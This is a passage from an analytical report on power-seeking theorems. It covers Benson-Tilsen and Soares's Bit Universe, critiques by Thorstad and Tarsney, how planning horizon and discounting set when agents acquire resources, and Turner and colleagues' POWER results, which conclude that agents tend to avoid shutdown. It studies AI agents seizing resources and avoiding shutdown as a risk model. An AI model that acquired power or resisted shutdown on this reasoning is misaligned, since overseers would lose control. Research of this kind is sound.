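Theorem 2 covers resources that the agent can use. Let u be the best result it can achieve outside region i without getting any resources from it. Suppose that some plan b for the other regions would do better than this, so that

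$$U(b) > u$$

and that a cheap lunch in region i, compatible with b, would supply the extra resources b requires. If the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

The agent is indifferent to region i, so that region adds the same constant k to its utility whatever happens there. If the agent takes the lunch and follows b, its utility is U(b) + k. A strategy with only null actions in region i gets no new resources from it, so its utility is at most u from the other regions and u + k in total. That is less than U(b) + k, so no such strategy is optimal.

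The GreaterWrong article asked for a comparison with the best alternative that involves no acquisition, and u provides exactly that.

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that cares a little about region i. Let

$$\Delta_i = \max_{s,\,s'} \left| U_i(s) - U_i(s') \right|$$

which is the difference in utility between the best and worst states the region could be in. The most harm the lunch can do, by the agent's own standards, is to turn the best state into the worst one, which costs $\Delta_i$. So if $U(b) > u + \Delta_i$, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. An agent may also take resources when this condition fails, since a lunch that barely disturbs the region costs it much less than $\Delta_i$.

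Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But their summary, that intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, is stronger than what they prove. Theorem 2 guarantees only one non-null action, and how much the agent takes depends on how much it can use.

### The Bit Universe

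In the paper's worked example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

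In a small example, there are two regions of four bits each. Region a is 0000 and has a weight of 1. Region h is 1111 and has a weight of 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. Without energy from h, the best the agent can do is burn two of region a's bits and flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits in h, it can flip all four in a, for a utility of 4. If it leaves even one bit in h unburned, it can reach only 3, so every optimal strategy burns all of h.

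The agent can sometimes leave one bit in h unburned. If we add a third region, 0111, with a weight of 1, there are five 0s outside h, one more than h has energy to flip. The agent can burn all of h and leave one 0 unflipped, or it can burn three bits in h and that 0, then flip the other four. Both strategies end with seven 1s.

The agent never leaves two bits in h unburned, as long as at least m of the bits outside h started as 0s and the agent gives every other region some weight. If it left two and a 0 remained outside h, it could burn one of the two and use the energy to flip that 0. If it left two and no 0 remained, h cannot have supplied all the energy, because the agent burned at most m − 2 bits there, so it must have burned a bit somewhere else. It would have done better to burn one of the two spare bits in h instead and, if the bit this saved was a 0, to burn the other spare bit to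 flip it.

The condition about 0s matters because if region a had started as 0111, the agent would have needed only one unit of energy, and burning the other three bits in h would have neither helped nor hurt it. Similarly, if there is another ignored region with four bits, the agent can take all its energy from there and leave h untouched.

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere doesn't protect the region where people live, since the agent could take resources from both places. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other living matter hold about 10⁸ joules more. In the Bit Universe, however, their reply works only while the agent still has 0s to flip. With a second ignored region, u is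 already 4, no plan can beat it, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Whether abundance protects people therefore depends on whether the agent's goal can always use more resources. Bostrom tries to show that it can with his example of an agent that keeps rechecking its paperclips. *New paper*, the announcement from MIRI, the research institute that Soares directed, adds a condition missing from the paper's own summary, which is that the agent must gain more from the resources than it uses up extracting them.

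The same numbers illustrate Theorem 3. If there are again two regions and the agent gives each 1 in region h a weight of w, then $\Delta_h$ is 4w, and the theorem applies when 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 0.5. At w = 0.4, burning all of h yields 4 and leaving it alone yields 3.6. At w = 0.6, leaving it alone yields 4.4, so the agent leaves it alone.

The agent spares h at w = 0.6 only because every bit there is already a 1. If h contained two 0s, the agent could always gain by burning one to flip the other. Whatever positive weight the agent gives to h, the region ends with at most one 0, and every other bit is either a 1 or burned.

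The agent sometimes leaves the region it values least alone and takes from one it values more. Suppose only three bits remain in the universe: a 1 with a weight of 1, a 0 with a weight of 2, and a 0 with a weight of 3. Burning the 1 to flip the most valuable bit gives a utility of 3. Burning the 0 with a weight of 2 instead gives a utility of 4, because the agent keeps the 1 and loses a bit that was adding nothing to its utility.

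### No uncertainty and no clock

In terms of the test pv > c from the previous section, the agent in this model always knows whether p is 0 or 1, and a cheap lunch has a c of 0. If the agent is certain to benefit from the resource, Theorem 2 applies and the agent takes it. If it is certain not to benefit, Theorem 1 leaves a tie. A c slightly above 0 would break the tie in favour of leaving the resource, and a p slightly above 0 would break it in favour of taking the resource. Neither theorem covers a resource that the agent may or may not need.

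The model also doesn't determine when the agent starts acquiring resources. In the first example, the agent has to burn four bits and flip four. If it does these one at a time, there are 70 possible sequences, and in 14 of them it always has enough energy for the next flip. It could burn all four bits before flipping any, for example, or burn each bit just before using the energy. All 14 sequences lead to the same final state, so all are optimal, and the theorems give no reason to expect stockpiling over gathering energy as needed. Likewise, suppose an agent is scored only on its final state and knows that the corridor door is locked. It could fetch the key before setting out or walk to the door and back first, and both strategies would be optimal.

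A modeller could add time pressure through the transition functions, for example by making a region's resources disappear after a certain step. Every optimal strategy that relies on those resources would then take them before they disappear. If the Bit Universe ended after ten steps, and the agent could burn a bit in h and flip one in region a during the same step, it would have to start burning by the sixth step, though any earlier start would work just as well.

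The model also has no planning horizon to vary, because the agent compares whole strategies up to the final state, without discounting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that the model is unsuited to predicting when an agent with limited knowledge and computation would start taking resources. They are confident that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates a perfect maximiser would very likely take the same resources if it could figure out how. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

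They also suggest that a bounded agent might pursue things an omniscient agent has no use for, such as computing power or information about mathematical truths that are hard to work out. If so, their model leaves out some of the resources an agent would have most reason to acquire early, since it could use them in all its later planning.

The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only awkwardly, for instance by a special rule that its actions stop having any effect once a region enters a certain state. Other agents appear only as parts of regions whose behaviour the agent can predict, so the model leaves out uncertainty about what rivals will do, which can be a strong reason to take a resource before it is needed.

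### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest criticism of the model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He criticizes a stronger claim than the one at issue here, that AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates this from two weaker claims: that some things, such as money, help with many goals, and that many agents will pursue those things. The second of these does not always follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

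Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 unsurprising, because they concern agents that don't care about a region at all. His example is that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. Theorem 3 covers agents that do care, but he argues that it shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one place to another, which most agents can and should do. In his view, a trade-off large enough to disempower humanity would be alarming, but nothing in the theorem makes one likely. This objection seems right, because Theorem 3 takes the size of the gain as given. In the Bit Universe, raising w from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to reverse the result.

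Thorstad also points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a large weight. The agent would then move resources into that region rather than out of it. But a large weight does not ensure that the agent will treat the region as its inhabitants would like. If the people in h want their bits to read 0101, an agent that gives h an enormous weight will still turn them into 1111. To protect the inhabitants, the designers would have to get the content of $U_h$ right as well as its weight.

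Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly conclude that designers should either give powerful agents goals that include what people value or avoid building agents that maximise a utility function. The real disagreement is over how hard it is to specify such goals, which their formal model doesn't address. In his later paper, Thorstad argues that language models already understand a good deal of morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused, citing the harm to people. This is evidence that GPT-4o can recognise the problem, but much weaker evidence about how a powerful agent would act.

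A further objection is that the agent is too clever, since it is supposed to be able to overpower humanity, and too simple, since its preferences amount to counting 1s. Thorstad lists ways a more sophisticated agent might resist harmful trade-offs, such as giving priority to regions that are badly off or refusing certain acts whatever their results. The model can include extra priority for a region, which raises $\Delta_i$ and makes the condition in Theorem 3 harder to meet. But the model scores only final states, so unless those states record how the agent got its resources, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that refuses to steal a key.

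Thorstad's restatement differs from the original in ways that matter for timing but not for these objections. He adds up utility over every time step, so the agent loses utility at each step that a bit stays at 0, which gives it a reason to start burning at once. He also allows the agent to burn only 1s. In his version of Theorem 2, the agent's actions outside the region stay the same after it takes the lunch. An indifferent agent's utility would then stay the same too, so no lunch could meet his condition. In the original, the agent uses the new resources to follow a better plan elsewhere.

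Tarsney gives the best reply to the complaint that the result is too narrow. He accepts much of the complaint, agreeing that theorems with such specific assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to a claim about many goals and situations. But his lottery framework, from the previous section, needs neither the regions nor the assumption that utility adds up across them.

In that framework, agents will sometimes pay for power, whereas a cheap lunch by definition uses nothing up. Suppose an agent can settle for a position worth 0.6 by its own standards, or try for a more powerful position worth 0.8, with a probability p of ending up with an outcome worth 0. It should try if

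$$0.8\,(1-p) > 0.6$$

which means p must be below 0.25. The threshold depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney uses this willingness to accept risk to answer Gallow's complaint that power can be valuable merely by definition, if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost. The proofs are elementary, he says, but they show that agents may give something up to gain power.

This does not answer Thorstad's point about designers. Tarsney assumes random goals, but people who build an agent don't choose its goals at random. Tarsney says the wider argument for catastrophic risk also needs the premise that designers can't be confident they have removed an agent's default tendencies before they deploy it, and he is unsure whether that will be a hard problem. His agents also consider every branch of a decision to its end, so their planning horizon always covers the whole decision.

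## How the planning horizon sets the moment of acquisition

An agent that looks H steps ahead can't prepare for a need until that need is within H steps. When it starts after that depends on how long the resource takes to get and what the agent loses by waiting. The results below were calculated for this report unless credited to a named paper.

### A need with a known date

Suppose an agent will need a resource at step 20, and getting the resource takes four steps. The agent must set out by step 16. At step t it sees outcomes up to step t + H, so it first notices the need at step 20 − H. If T is the date of the need and L is the lead time, the onset of acquisition has to satisfy

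$$T-H \;\le\; \text{onset} \;\le\; T-L$$

An agent with a lookahead of three notices the need at step 17. It can't get the resource until step 21, one step too late, so it has no reason to set out. An agent with a lookahead of four notices at step 16 and has to leave at once. An agent with a lookahead of twelve notices at step 8 and can start at any step from 8 to 16.

The extra lookahead lets the agent start early but doesn't make starting early better. If the resource is certain to stay available at the same cost, all nine starting steps lead to the same result. If the agent also discounts, it will prefer the last of them, because a cost of 2 incurred eight steps later counts as only 0.86 at γ = 0.9. The agent with a lookahead of twelve then starts at step 16, as does the agent with a lookahead of four.

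An unreliable lead time is one reason to start sooner. If an agent needs a resource at step 20, and fetching it is equally likely to take four steps or eight, an agent that leaves at step 16 will be late half the time. An agent that can look ahead at least eight steps can leave at step 12 and always have the resource in time.

The lookahead must also cover the delay between getting the resource and benefiting from it, so the agent in the corridor needs a lookahead of fifteen steps even though fetching the key takes only two.

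A very long lookahead can remove the reason to fetch the key early. An agent that looks 39 steps ahead without discounting sees that it will reach the target even if it has to walk back from a locked door to get the key. Fetching the key first and going back for it both earn a reward of 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. It will prefer to take the key first only if it has some reason to arrive sooner, such as discounting.

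### When waiting is costly

Suppose there is a probability r at each step that the resource disappears before the agent sets out for it. The agent can see whether the resource is still there, and pays c when it sets out. With k steps left until the need, starting now is better than starting at the next step if

$$rV\gamma^k > c\,\bigl(1-(1-r)\gamma\bigr)$$

where V is the benefit of having the resource when the need comes. The left side is the expected loss from the resource disappearing during the wait, and the right side is what the agent saves by paying later, or not at all if the resource has gone. If r is zero, the condition never holds for an agent that discounts.

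The planning horizon determines when an agent starts only if the agent would start as soon as it saw the need. With V = 10, c = 2 and r = 0.05, an agent with γ = 0.99 would want to start as much as 142 steps ahead, so a shorter lookahead delays its start. For a need at step 20, it starts at step 8 if it looks twelve steps ahead, and at step 2 if it looks eighteen. An agent with γ = 0.9 wants to start only five steps ahead, at step 15, so increasing its lookahead from five steps to twelve or a hundred changes nothing.

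When two agents compete for a resource, the outcome depends on which one looks further ahead. Suppose an agent and its rival will both need the only copy of a resource at step 20 and are equally close to it. The rival has a lookahead of ten, so it sees the need at step 10 and sets out immediately. An agent with a lookahead of twelve can get there first by leaving at step 9. An agent with a lookahead of eight doesn't notice the need until step 12, when the rival is already on its way.

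### A need that may come at any time

Often the agent doesn't know when the need will arise. Let λ be the probability that it arises at any given step, if it hasn't already, and suppose the agent can no longer get the resource once it does. The probability that the need arises within H steps is 1 − (1−λ)^H, so an agent that ignores everything beyond its lookahead acquires the resource when

$$\bigl(1-(1-\lambda)^H\bigr)V > c$$

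The agent must look further ahead when the need is rarer. With V = 10 and c = 2, it must look at least 5 steps ahead if λ = 0.05, and at least 23 if λ = 0.01.

In this case, a short horizon prevents acquisition altogether. With λ = 0.05, an agent with a lookahead of four expects the resource to bring it 1.85, which is less than the cost of 2. It gets the same result at every step until the need arises, and then loses 10 because it lacks the resource. There is a 99 per cent chance of this happening within a hundred steps. An agent with a lookahead of five acquires the resource at the first step.

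Waiting doesn't help the agent with the longer lookahead. If it delays the purchase by one step, it avoids the cost c only when the need arises during that step, in which case it loses V. Without discounting, buying now is therefore better than buying at the next step by λ(V − c), or 0.4 in this example.

A lead time raises the threshold, because the agent gets no benefit if the need arises before the resource does. If the resource takes L steps to get and the agent pays at the outset, the condition becomes

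$$\bigl((1-\lambda)^{L-1}-(1-\lambda)^H\bigr)V > c$$

With λ = 0.05 and a lead time of four, the smallest sufficient lookahead rises from 5 to 9.

### How discounting changes the timing

An agent that discounts has no point beyond which it sees nothing. If it will need the resource k steps from now with probability p, and has to buy now or never, it buys when $pV\gamma^k > c$, which is the same as

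$$k < \frac{\ln(pV/c)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With p = 0.4, V = 10 and c = 2, buying is worthwhile up to 6 steps ahead at γ = 0.9 and up to 68 steps ahead at γ = 0.99. In the corridor, moving the door further away made no difference to a discounting agent, because fetching the key only delayed the same distant reward. Distance matters here because the agent pays immediately and benefits later.

A discounting agent also buys earlier when the resource is more valuable. If V rises from 10 to 1,000, the agent with γ = 0.9 buys up to 50 steps ahead. An agent with a fixed lookahead of 12 steps would not prepare for a need 50 steps away, however large V is.

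The two kinds of horizon give similar answers when the need may come at any time. An agent that discounts and has no fixed lookahead should buy when

$$\frac{\lambda\gamma V}{1-\gamma(1-\lambda)} > c$$

With the same V and c, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) must exceed 6 when λ = 0.05 and 26 when λ = 0.01. The corresponding lookaheads were 5 and 23.

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) measures the effective horizon as the number of steps after which half the total weight on future rewards has passed, rather than as 1/(1−γ). This gives about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99. Hutter observes that every horizon is too short for some task. For example, a horizon of five is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

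Hutter also describes an agent that becomes more farsighted with age. It gives the reward at step k of its life a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), which makes its effective horizon about as long as the life it has already lived. He suggests that people are somewhat similar, since they rarely plan for more years than they have lived. In the choice above, with p = 0.4, such an agent will acquire a resource up to 4 steps before a possible need when it is 10 steps old, and up to 41 steps before when it is 100 steps old. An observer who measured this lead time early in the agent's life would badly underestimate how far ahead it would acquire resources when older.

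### Resources that produce more resources

Suppose a machine takes 5 units to acquire and produces 1 unit at every later step. Acquiring it yields a net gain only if the agent looks more than five steps ahead or, for an agent that discounts, if the discount factor γ is above 0.83. The machine starts producing as soon as the agent has it, so each step of delay loses a unit, even if the agent has no need that arises at a particular date.

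The loss is larger when the agent can use the output to buy more machines. Suppose the agent starts with 5 units and wants as many as possible at step 20. If it buys a machine whenever it can afford one, it has eight machines by step 14. It should then stop buying, because a machine bought at step 15 would produce only the 5 units it cost by step 20. The agent finishes with 52 units. If it had waited until step 5 to buy the first machine, it would have finished with 22.

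In this example, an agent that looks five steps ahead sees no profit in buying a machine and finishes with the 5 units it started with. An agent that looks six steps ahead buys machines at the same steps as one that plans to step 20, and also finishes with 52 units, as long as it knows when the task ends and doesn't plan past that point. If it always assumes that six more steps remain, it keeps buying until step 19 and finishes with 21 units and many machines it can no longer use.

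### Fixed end dates and the turnpike

Economists and control engineers have studied plans of this kind in turnpike theory. The term goes back to Dorfman and colleagues, who in 1958 compared a good long-term plan to a long car journey. If the destination is far enough away, "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if this adds a few miles at either end. In many planning problems, the best plan moves quickly to the best steady state, stays near it for most of the time, and leaves it only towards the end.

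*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) illustrates this with a fishery. The state x is the density of fish, and the planner chooses a fishing rate u between 0 and 5. The density changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), and with the paper's parameters, the profit at each moment is 2xu − x − 2u. The most profitable steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25.

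A planner that starts with a fish density of 0.5 doesn't fish until the density reaches 2.75. One that starts with a density of 4.5 fishes at the maximum rate until the density falls to 2.75. Both then fish at the steady rate until near the end, when they switch to the maximum rate. Profit in the steady state is 5.125 per unit of time. The switch raises it to 14.75 at first, and it then falls as the stock shrinks, but the plan gives no value to fish left when it ends.

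The behaviour near the end depends on how the planning problem treats the stock that remains. In one variant, Faulwasser and Grüne add a reward for a large final stock, and the best plan gives up some immediate gain in the final stretch to build it. In another, they require a final density of 3, and the plan leaves its steady state of 3.64 to meet the requirement. An agent that gathers more just before the end may therefore only be responding to how its designers score its final holdings, rather than foreseeing a later need.

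For the onset of acquisition, the most useful result is that the end often has very little effect on the beginning. In the exponential version of the turnpike property, the distance between the best plan at time t and the steady state is at most

$$C\,\bigl(\rho^{\,t}+\rho^{\,T-t}\bigr)$$

where T is here the length of the plan, ρ is a number below 1, and C is a constant. The term with T − t bounds the effect of the end. With ρ = 0.8, an end 20 steps away contributes only about 1 per cent of C. In problems like this, lengthening the horizon brings the start of acquisition forward only up to a point. Once the agent plans far enough ahead to find the turnpike worth joining, looking further hardly changes its first steps.

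An approaching end can also affect how much risk an agent takes with its resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that must stop when their resources run out. It finds that when resources are low, agents with long horizons generally act conservatively and agents with short horizons take risks, even though their stated utility function is risk-neutral. The model assumes a single resource and an agent that knows exactly how its world works.

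Suppose that at each step an agent can either take 1 unit safely or gamble, with an even chance of gaining 3 units or gaining nothing and having to stop forever. If it looks one step ahead, it gambles, because the gamble is worth 1.5 units on average. If it looks two steps ahead, its best plan is to take the safe unit now and gamble at the next step, for an average total of 2.5 units. If it replans at every step with the same two-step lookahead, it takes the safe unit each time and always puts off the gamble.

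### Why an agent might gather forever

In that example, replanning keeps the agent safe, but in others it stops the agent from ever using what it has gathered. Suppose an agent has a fund that grows by 10 per cent per step and that it can spend only once. The agent considers only the current step and the next, so it compares spending 100 now with spending 110 at the next step, and waits. At the next step, it compares 110 with 121 and waits again. A longer horizon would make no difference, because the agent would always plan to spend the fund at the last step it considers, and that step moves one step later each time the agent replans.

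The problem can occur even when the reward is bounded. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, never reaching 1. With a lookahead of two, the agent always prefers the slightly larger reward at the next step, so it never collects anything. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports similar procrastination in a simulated agent.

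Economists call such an agent time-inconsistent, because at later steps it rejects the plan it made earlier. Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when this can't happen. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent gives, at step k, to a reward at step t. The agent is consistent in every environment if and only if

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

for some number $\alpha_k$ at each step k. In other words, growing older may scale all the remaining weights by the same factor but must not change their proportions. A moving lookahead of two breaks this condition. At the first step, the agent gives a reward at the third step no weight, and one step later it gives that reward full weight.

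A need with a fixed date doesn't cause the same trouble, because the agent gets closer to it at every step. An agent that needs a resource at step 20 may wait at first, but by step 16 it can see that it has to leave. The trouble arises when waiting always offers something better and nothing forces a choice. Lattimore and Hutter think this is why game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely show serious inconsistency, since most strategic games don't reward endless delay.

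An agent with an unlimited horizon can fail in much the same way, even if it never changes its plan. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses an agent that chooses when to switch from preparing to collecting reward. With a lifetime of 110 steps, the agent does best by switching at step 10, for a total reward of 100. As the lifetime grows, the best switching point moves later, and with an infinite lifetime the agent never switches and earns nothing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar agent that believes its horizon is infinite and keeps maintaining a reservoir of resources it never uses.

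Procrastination can also keep an agent from ever acquiring a resource. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) retells the economist George Akerlof's example of a person who has to send a package. Sending it takes effort c, each day of delay brings a loss of x, and the person exaggerates any effort due today by a factor of b. Waiting until tomorrow therefore appears to save (b − 1)c in effort for a loss of x. If (b − 1)c is greater than x, the person puts off sending the package every day.

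The same bias would affect an agent facing a need that may come at any time. With λ = 0.05, V = 10 and c = 2, buying now was better by 0.4 than buying at the next step. If the agent exaggerates present costs by half, waiting appears to save 1, so it always plans to buy the resource at the next step and still doesn't have it when the need arises. This happens however far ahead the agent looks, though an observer who saw only its behaviour could easily mistake it for a myopic one.

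### Remedies for procrastination

Giving the agent a fixed end date restores consistency. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) does this by having its agents care only about rewards up to a certain step. Many receding-horizon methods similarly shorten the lookahead as the end approaches, as in the example with the machines. However, the designer has to know the end date, and the agent may still put everything off until the last moment. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent with a lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and earns 10/11, but it earns nothing if someone switches it off after nine steps.

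Geometric discounting, which uses a constant γ, is also consistent. In the same example, an agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and then takes 3/4. The reward can never exceed 1, so any further gain is too small to justify the delay. With the fund that grows by 10 per cent per step, an agent with γ = 0.95 values 110 received at the next step as 104.5 now. That is more than the 100 it could spend now, so it waits, and it never spends the fund. Discounting prevents endless gathering only if γ multiplied by the growth factor eventually falls below 1. For this fund, either γ would have to be below 0.91 or the growth would have to slow down.

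An agent can get most of this benefit without discounting over an infinite future. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little by changing its plans, so a designer can cut off geometric discounting after enough steps. At γ = 0.9, only 1 per cent of the total weight lies beyond 44 steps. At γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to reach that point, far more than an exhaustive search can cover in most tasks.

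Other remedies leave the weights alone and change how the agent treats its later choices. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) distinguishes a naive agent, which replans at every moment, from one that commits to its original plan and one that anticipates its changes of mind. A receding-horizon agent can commit by carrying out several steps of each plan before replanning. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent that carries out both steps of its two-step plan waits once and then collects 2/3. But it can't respond to anything it learns between the two steps.

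The agent that anticipates its changes of mind treats its future selves as other players in a game. It should wait if it expects its next self to collect the reward, and collect now if it expects its next self to wait. This leads to two stable patterns, in which the agent would collect the reward either at any odd-numbered step or at any even-numbered step. The first self prefers the even pattern, which earns 2/3 rather than 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one stable solution exists under their assumptions, but there may be several with different rewards, and it is unclear how the selves would settle on one. They see this as a reason to choose consistent weights from the start.

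A simpler rule comes from *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, in an example about someone who keeps putting off the washing-up. They can stop putting it off by assuming that they will never do what they don't do now. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent following this rule takes 1/2 immediately. But the rule would also make an agent acquire resources too early. The agent that needs a resource at step 20 and looks ahead twelve steps would set out at step 8 even if waiting carried no risk, because it would compare acquiring the resource now only with never having it.

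### Estimating value at the edge of the search

So far, a short lookahead has meant that the agent gave no weight to anything beyond it. Many planners instead add an estimate of how good the situation will be when the search stops. They choose the plan that maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^H\,\hat V(s_H)$$

where $\hat V(s_H)$ is the estimated value of the state the agent expects to be in after H steps. Hutter mentions chess programs, which search a limited number of moves and then assign a heuristic reward to the position they reach. If the estimate is exactly right, a lookahead of one step is enough for the agent to act optimally.

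In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, an agent that looks two steps ahead can fetch the key and return to the start, or move two cells closer to the door without it. The true values of the resulting states are 0.254 and 0.240. An agent that has learned these values fetches the key, although its search reaches neither the door nor the target. If it undervalues the state with the key by 6 per cent, it leaves the key behind. A longer search makes such errors less important, because the estimate's weight in the comparison is multiplied by γ with each extra step.

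An observer therefore can't predict from search depth alone when an agent will start acquiring resources. The agent with a lookahead of three, which noticed its need too late, could have left by step 16 if its value estimate at the edge of the search had given enough extra value to states in which it had the resource. The timing formulas for a fixed lookahead apply only to agents that ignore everything beyond that lookahead. For other agents, the relevant horizon is how far ahead the estimate extends, which depends on how the agent learned it.

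In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) give some experimental evidence that foresight missing from a short search can come from another source. They simulated a bird in a small gridworld, looking for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Whenever the bird eats a worm, another appears in a different corridor, up to eight steps away. They varied the bird's planning depth from 0 to 9 and compared a bird rewarded only for eating with one that could also get a bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently. They tuned the bonus separately for each depth.

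At some intermediate depths, the bird with the tuned reward did at least as well as an ordinary bird that planned two steps further. At a depth of eight or more, where the bird could always see the worm, the bonus gave no advantage. The result only indirectly supports the idea that something other than depth can make up for a short search. The bonus made the bird explore systematically when the worm was out of sight, but it didn't estimate the value of a position, and the bird had nothing to store for later.

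Turnpike theory gives one way to estimate the value of a stored resource. Near the steady state, one more unit of the resource has a nearly constant value, so a planner can stop its search early and value each remaining unit at that amount. *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2018) uses the turnpike property to construct a terminal cost for each short plan, so that a series of short plans approximates the solution to a long problem.

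In the fishery, the steady-state price works out at about 1.27 for each unit of fish density. An agent that considers only its immediate profit fishes whenever the density is above 1, and so depletes the stock. If it also charges itself a price w for each unit by which fishing lowers the density, it fishes only when

$$x > \frac{2}{2-w}$$

At a price of 1.27, the threshold is 2.75, exactly the density at which fishing starts under the long plan. The agent lets a small stock grow and then harvests it sustainably, without looking ahead.

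The wrong price can also produce the endless gathering described above. At a price of 1.6, the threshold rises to 5, the highest density the habitat can sustain, so an agent that starts with fewer fish lets the stock grow and never catches any. The essay *P₂B* suggests that something similar can happen when planners replace parts of their reasoning with rules of thumb, arguing that they often end up pursuing things like money as final goals. Such an agent would acquire resources early, but neither its lookahead nor any future need would explain when it started.

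## Farsightedness and power in Markov decision processes

The timing formulas so far concern an agent with a known need, or a known chance of one. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can instead ask for what share of possible goals it is best to keep options open, and whether that share grows as the agent becomes more farsighted. Turner, Smith and colleagues study this in Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, revised 2021). They represent a goal as a reward function that assigns a number to every state, and look for what optimal policies have in common across many such functions.

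### How POWER is defined

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the value of state s when the agent follows the best policy for reward function R. The average of this value over many reward functions measures how well the agent could do from s across different goals.

The plain average has two defects. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which the agent can no longer affect. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights on successive rewards add up to 1/(1−γ). Their measure, written POWER in capitals, corrects both:

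$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Dividing by γ cancels the one-step delay before the remaining rewards begin, and multiplying by 1−γ turns their weighted total into a weighted average. POWER is therefore the average reward per step the agent could get from the next step on. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A permanent state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, since the agent gets one random reward forever. If the agent can instead move to either of two permanent states, it picks the better one, and the larger of two random draws averages 2/3. With m permanent states to choose from, POWER is m/(m+1).

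The POWER of a state can also depend on γ. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state from which it must come straight back. The POWER of its position is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$$

which falls from 0.667 when γ is near 0 to 0.583 when γ is near 1. To a shortsighted agent, the neighbouring state is as good an option as staying. A farsighted agent allows for the fact that it can be there only every other step.

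An older measure called empowerment has an explicit horizon, n. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and that in some worlds the measure differs between odd and even n, however large n gets.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose an agent must choose between two hallways of equal length. The left one leads to a single permanent state, and the right one leads to a choice of two. If a reward function makes left better, we can make right better by swapping the rewards of the two hallways and swapping the reward of the left permanent state with that of one on the right. The agent can then get on the right the rewards it preferred on the left. Every reward function that makes left better therefore has its own partner that makes right better, so right is better under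 at least as many reward functions as left is.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They describe an agent's options by the discounted number of visits that each policy makes to each state. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the action with more options is optimal for "most" reward functions and leads to states with more POWER for most distributions over reward functions. "Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions strictly favour the action with more options as strictly favour the other. This definition allows an even split, but the result holds for any γ and does not require uniform rewards.

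These results require symmetries that Turner and colleagues say are hard to satisfy. A single pairwise swap of states must turn every option on the smaller side into an option on the larger side, including the states the agent passes through. For the result about optimal actions, the agent must also be able to reach the states on each side only by choosing that side at the fork. For the result about POWER, it must be unable to return to the fork after choosing the smaller side.

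A more widely applicable theorem covers the case γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The route to a cycle doesn't affect that average, so it is enough to compare the cycles in which the agent could end up, counting a permanent state as a cycle. If one set of cycles contains a copy of another set, and neither shares states with the agent's remaining useful cycles, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. It also tends not to end up in any particular permanent state when it could reach others.

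Modellers often represent shutdown as one permanent state, and Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, the game stays on one final screen if a ghost kills the player, but thousands of endings remain possible if the player survives. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even if they are nothing like the game's own scoring.

### How the share changes with the horizon

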